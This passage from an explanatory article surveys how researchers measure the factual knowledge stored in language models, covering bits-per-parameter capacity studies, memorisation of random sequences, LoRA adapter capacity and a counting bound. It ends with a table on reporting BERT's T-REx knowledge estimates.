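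Many of the errors that strong models make on this test therefore probably involve facts they have stored. But the 95% to 98% figure isn't an estimate of how much these models know about the world. Calderon and colleagues caution that Wikipedia facts are relatively prominent and that the findings may not hold elsewhere.

Failed recall also doesn't imply that the answer was readable at an intermediate layer, because the model may never have retrieved it in response to that question. Researchers could test this on Gemma 3, whose weights are public, by checking every layer for the answer on questions where the model failed to recall a fact it encodes.

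### Capacity in bits per parameter

Another line of research measures storage in bits. If 200 birth cities are equally likely, learning which one is right takes $\log_2 200 \approx 7.6$ bits. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on invented biographies, so they knew exactly how much information the text contained:

| Fact about a person | Possible values | Bits |
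|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.0 |
| University | 300 | 8.2 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.0 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.6 |
| Main subject of study | 100 | 6.6 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.0 |
| City of work | Follows from the employer | 0 |

Together these come to about 47.6 bits per person. Allen-Zhu and Li then subtracted whatever uncertainty the trained model still had. For $N$ people and $P$ parameters, the capacity ratio is

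$$\frac{N\log_2\dfrac{N_0}{e^{p_1}} + N\log_2\dfrac{S_0}{e^{p_2}}}{P}$$

Here $N_0$ is the number of possible names, $S_0$ is the number of possible combinations of facts, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the model's losses on names and facts. A model that knows every fact about a person has $p_2 = 0$ and gets the full 47.6 bits.

Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each fact appeared 100 times. No model stored more than 2.3 bits per parameter.

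In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, for GPT-style models. They trained the models on random sequences of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, and measured how much the trained models could compress them. For example, a random sequence of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 takes 704 bits to store. If encoding it with the model's probabilities takes only 200 bits, the model has memorised the other 504 bits.

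Random sequences work well for measuring the most a model can memorise, but they aren't facts, and the models in the main table of capacities have at most 7 million parameters. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text memorise specifics until they are full and then start replacing them with general patterns, so how full a model is doesn't determine how many facts it holds.

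It might seem possible to convert these ratios into a number of facts. BERT-base has about 110 million parameters, so at 2 bits each it could hold 220 million bits, enough for 14 million birth dates or 220 million pronouns. Neither number says anything about what BERT learned, for several reasons:

- Facts differ in how many bits they need. A probe would count a person's city of work as a separate fact, although it costs nothing to store once the model knows the employer and where that employer is based.
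- Bits give credit for partial knowledge. A model that has narrowed a birth city from 200 candidates to ten equally likely ones has learned 4.3 of the 7.6 bits, but it ranks the right city first only about one time in ten.
- The ratios are maxima for favourable training. When seven eighths of the training tokens were useless text, Allen-Zhu and Li found that capacity for useful facts fell to a twentieth, even though each fact appeared 100 times.
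- Stored bits may be inaccessible. Allen-Zhu and Li cite earlier work in which models memorised biographies word for word, after seeing each in a single wording, but could use almost none of the facts to answer questions.

A model's measured capacity also depends on how long it trains and on how much data. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights added to a frozen model. With the largest dataset, several adapters had a measured capacity of zero because training ended before they had memorised any sequence well enough to count, though at least one had learned the general statistics of the data. The paper therefore treats its estimates as lower bounds.

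What bits can provide is a limit. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) gives the counting argument. A model with $W$ parameters of $b$ bits each has at most $2^{bW}$ possible settings. If each of $K$ questions can have any of $V$ answers, there are $V^K$ possible sets of facts, and a design that can store any of them needs at least one setting for each:

$$2^{bW} \ge V^K \quad\Rightarrow\quad W \ge \frac{K\log_2 V}{b}$$

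Storing the 34,017 T-REx facts takes at least about 32,000 parameters, assuming a vocabulary of 30,000 words and 16-bit parameters. BERT-base has more than 3,000 times as many, so this limit can't explain why it fails most of the test. Most of BERT's parameters serve other purposes, though, and it wasn't trained on T-REx alone.

### Reporting an estimate

An estimate of total knowledge is useful only if readers can tell which total it is and how the researchers obtained it. For BERT on T-REx, the necessary details would be:

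| Item | BERT-base on T-REx |
|---|---|
| Test set | 34,017 facts in 41 relation types, one English template per type, one-token answers |
| Readout | A separately trained head of 24 million parameters for each of 12 layers, scored by P@1 |
| Pooling rule | A fact counts if any layer ranks the right word first |
| Controls | No correction for guessing, for chance across layers or for what the heads learned themselves |
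| Stated facts | About 9,900, of which perhaps 4,000 are easy to guess |
| Recovered facts | 11,400 to 12,300, depending on rounding and the meaning of the 18% |
| Stored facts | No estimate |

The range for recovered facts reflects only the arithmetic. A proper range would also allow for other wordings, other heads and lucky guesses. For a generative model, researchers should also state how many samples they took per question and whether reasoning was on, and report each method's results separately before combining them.
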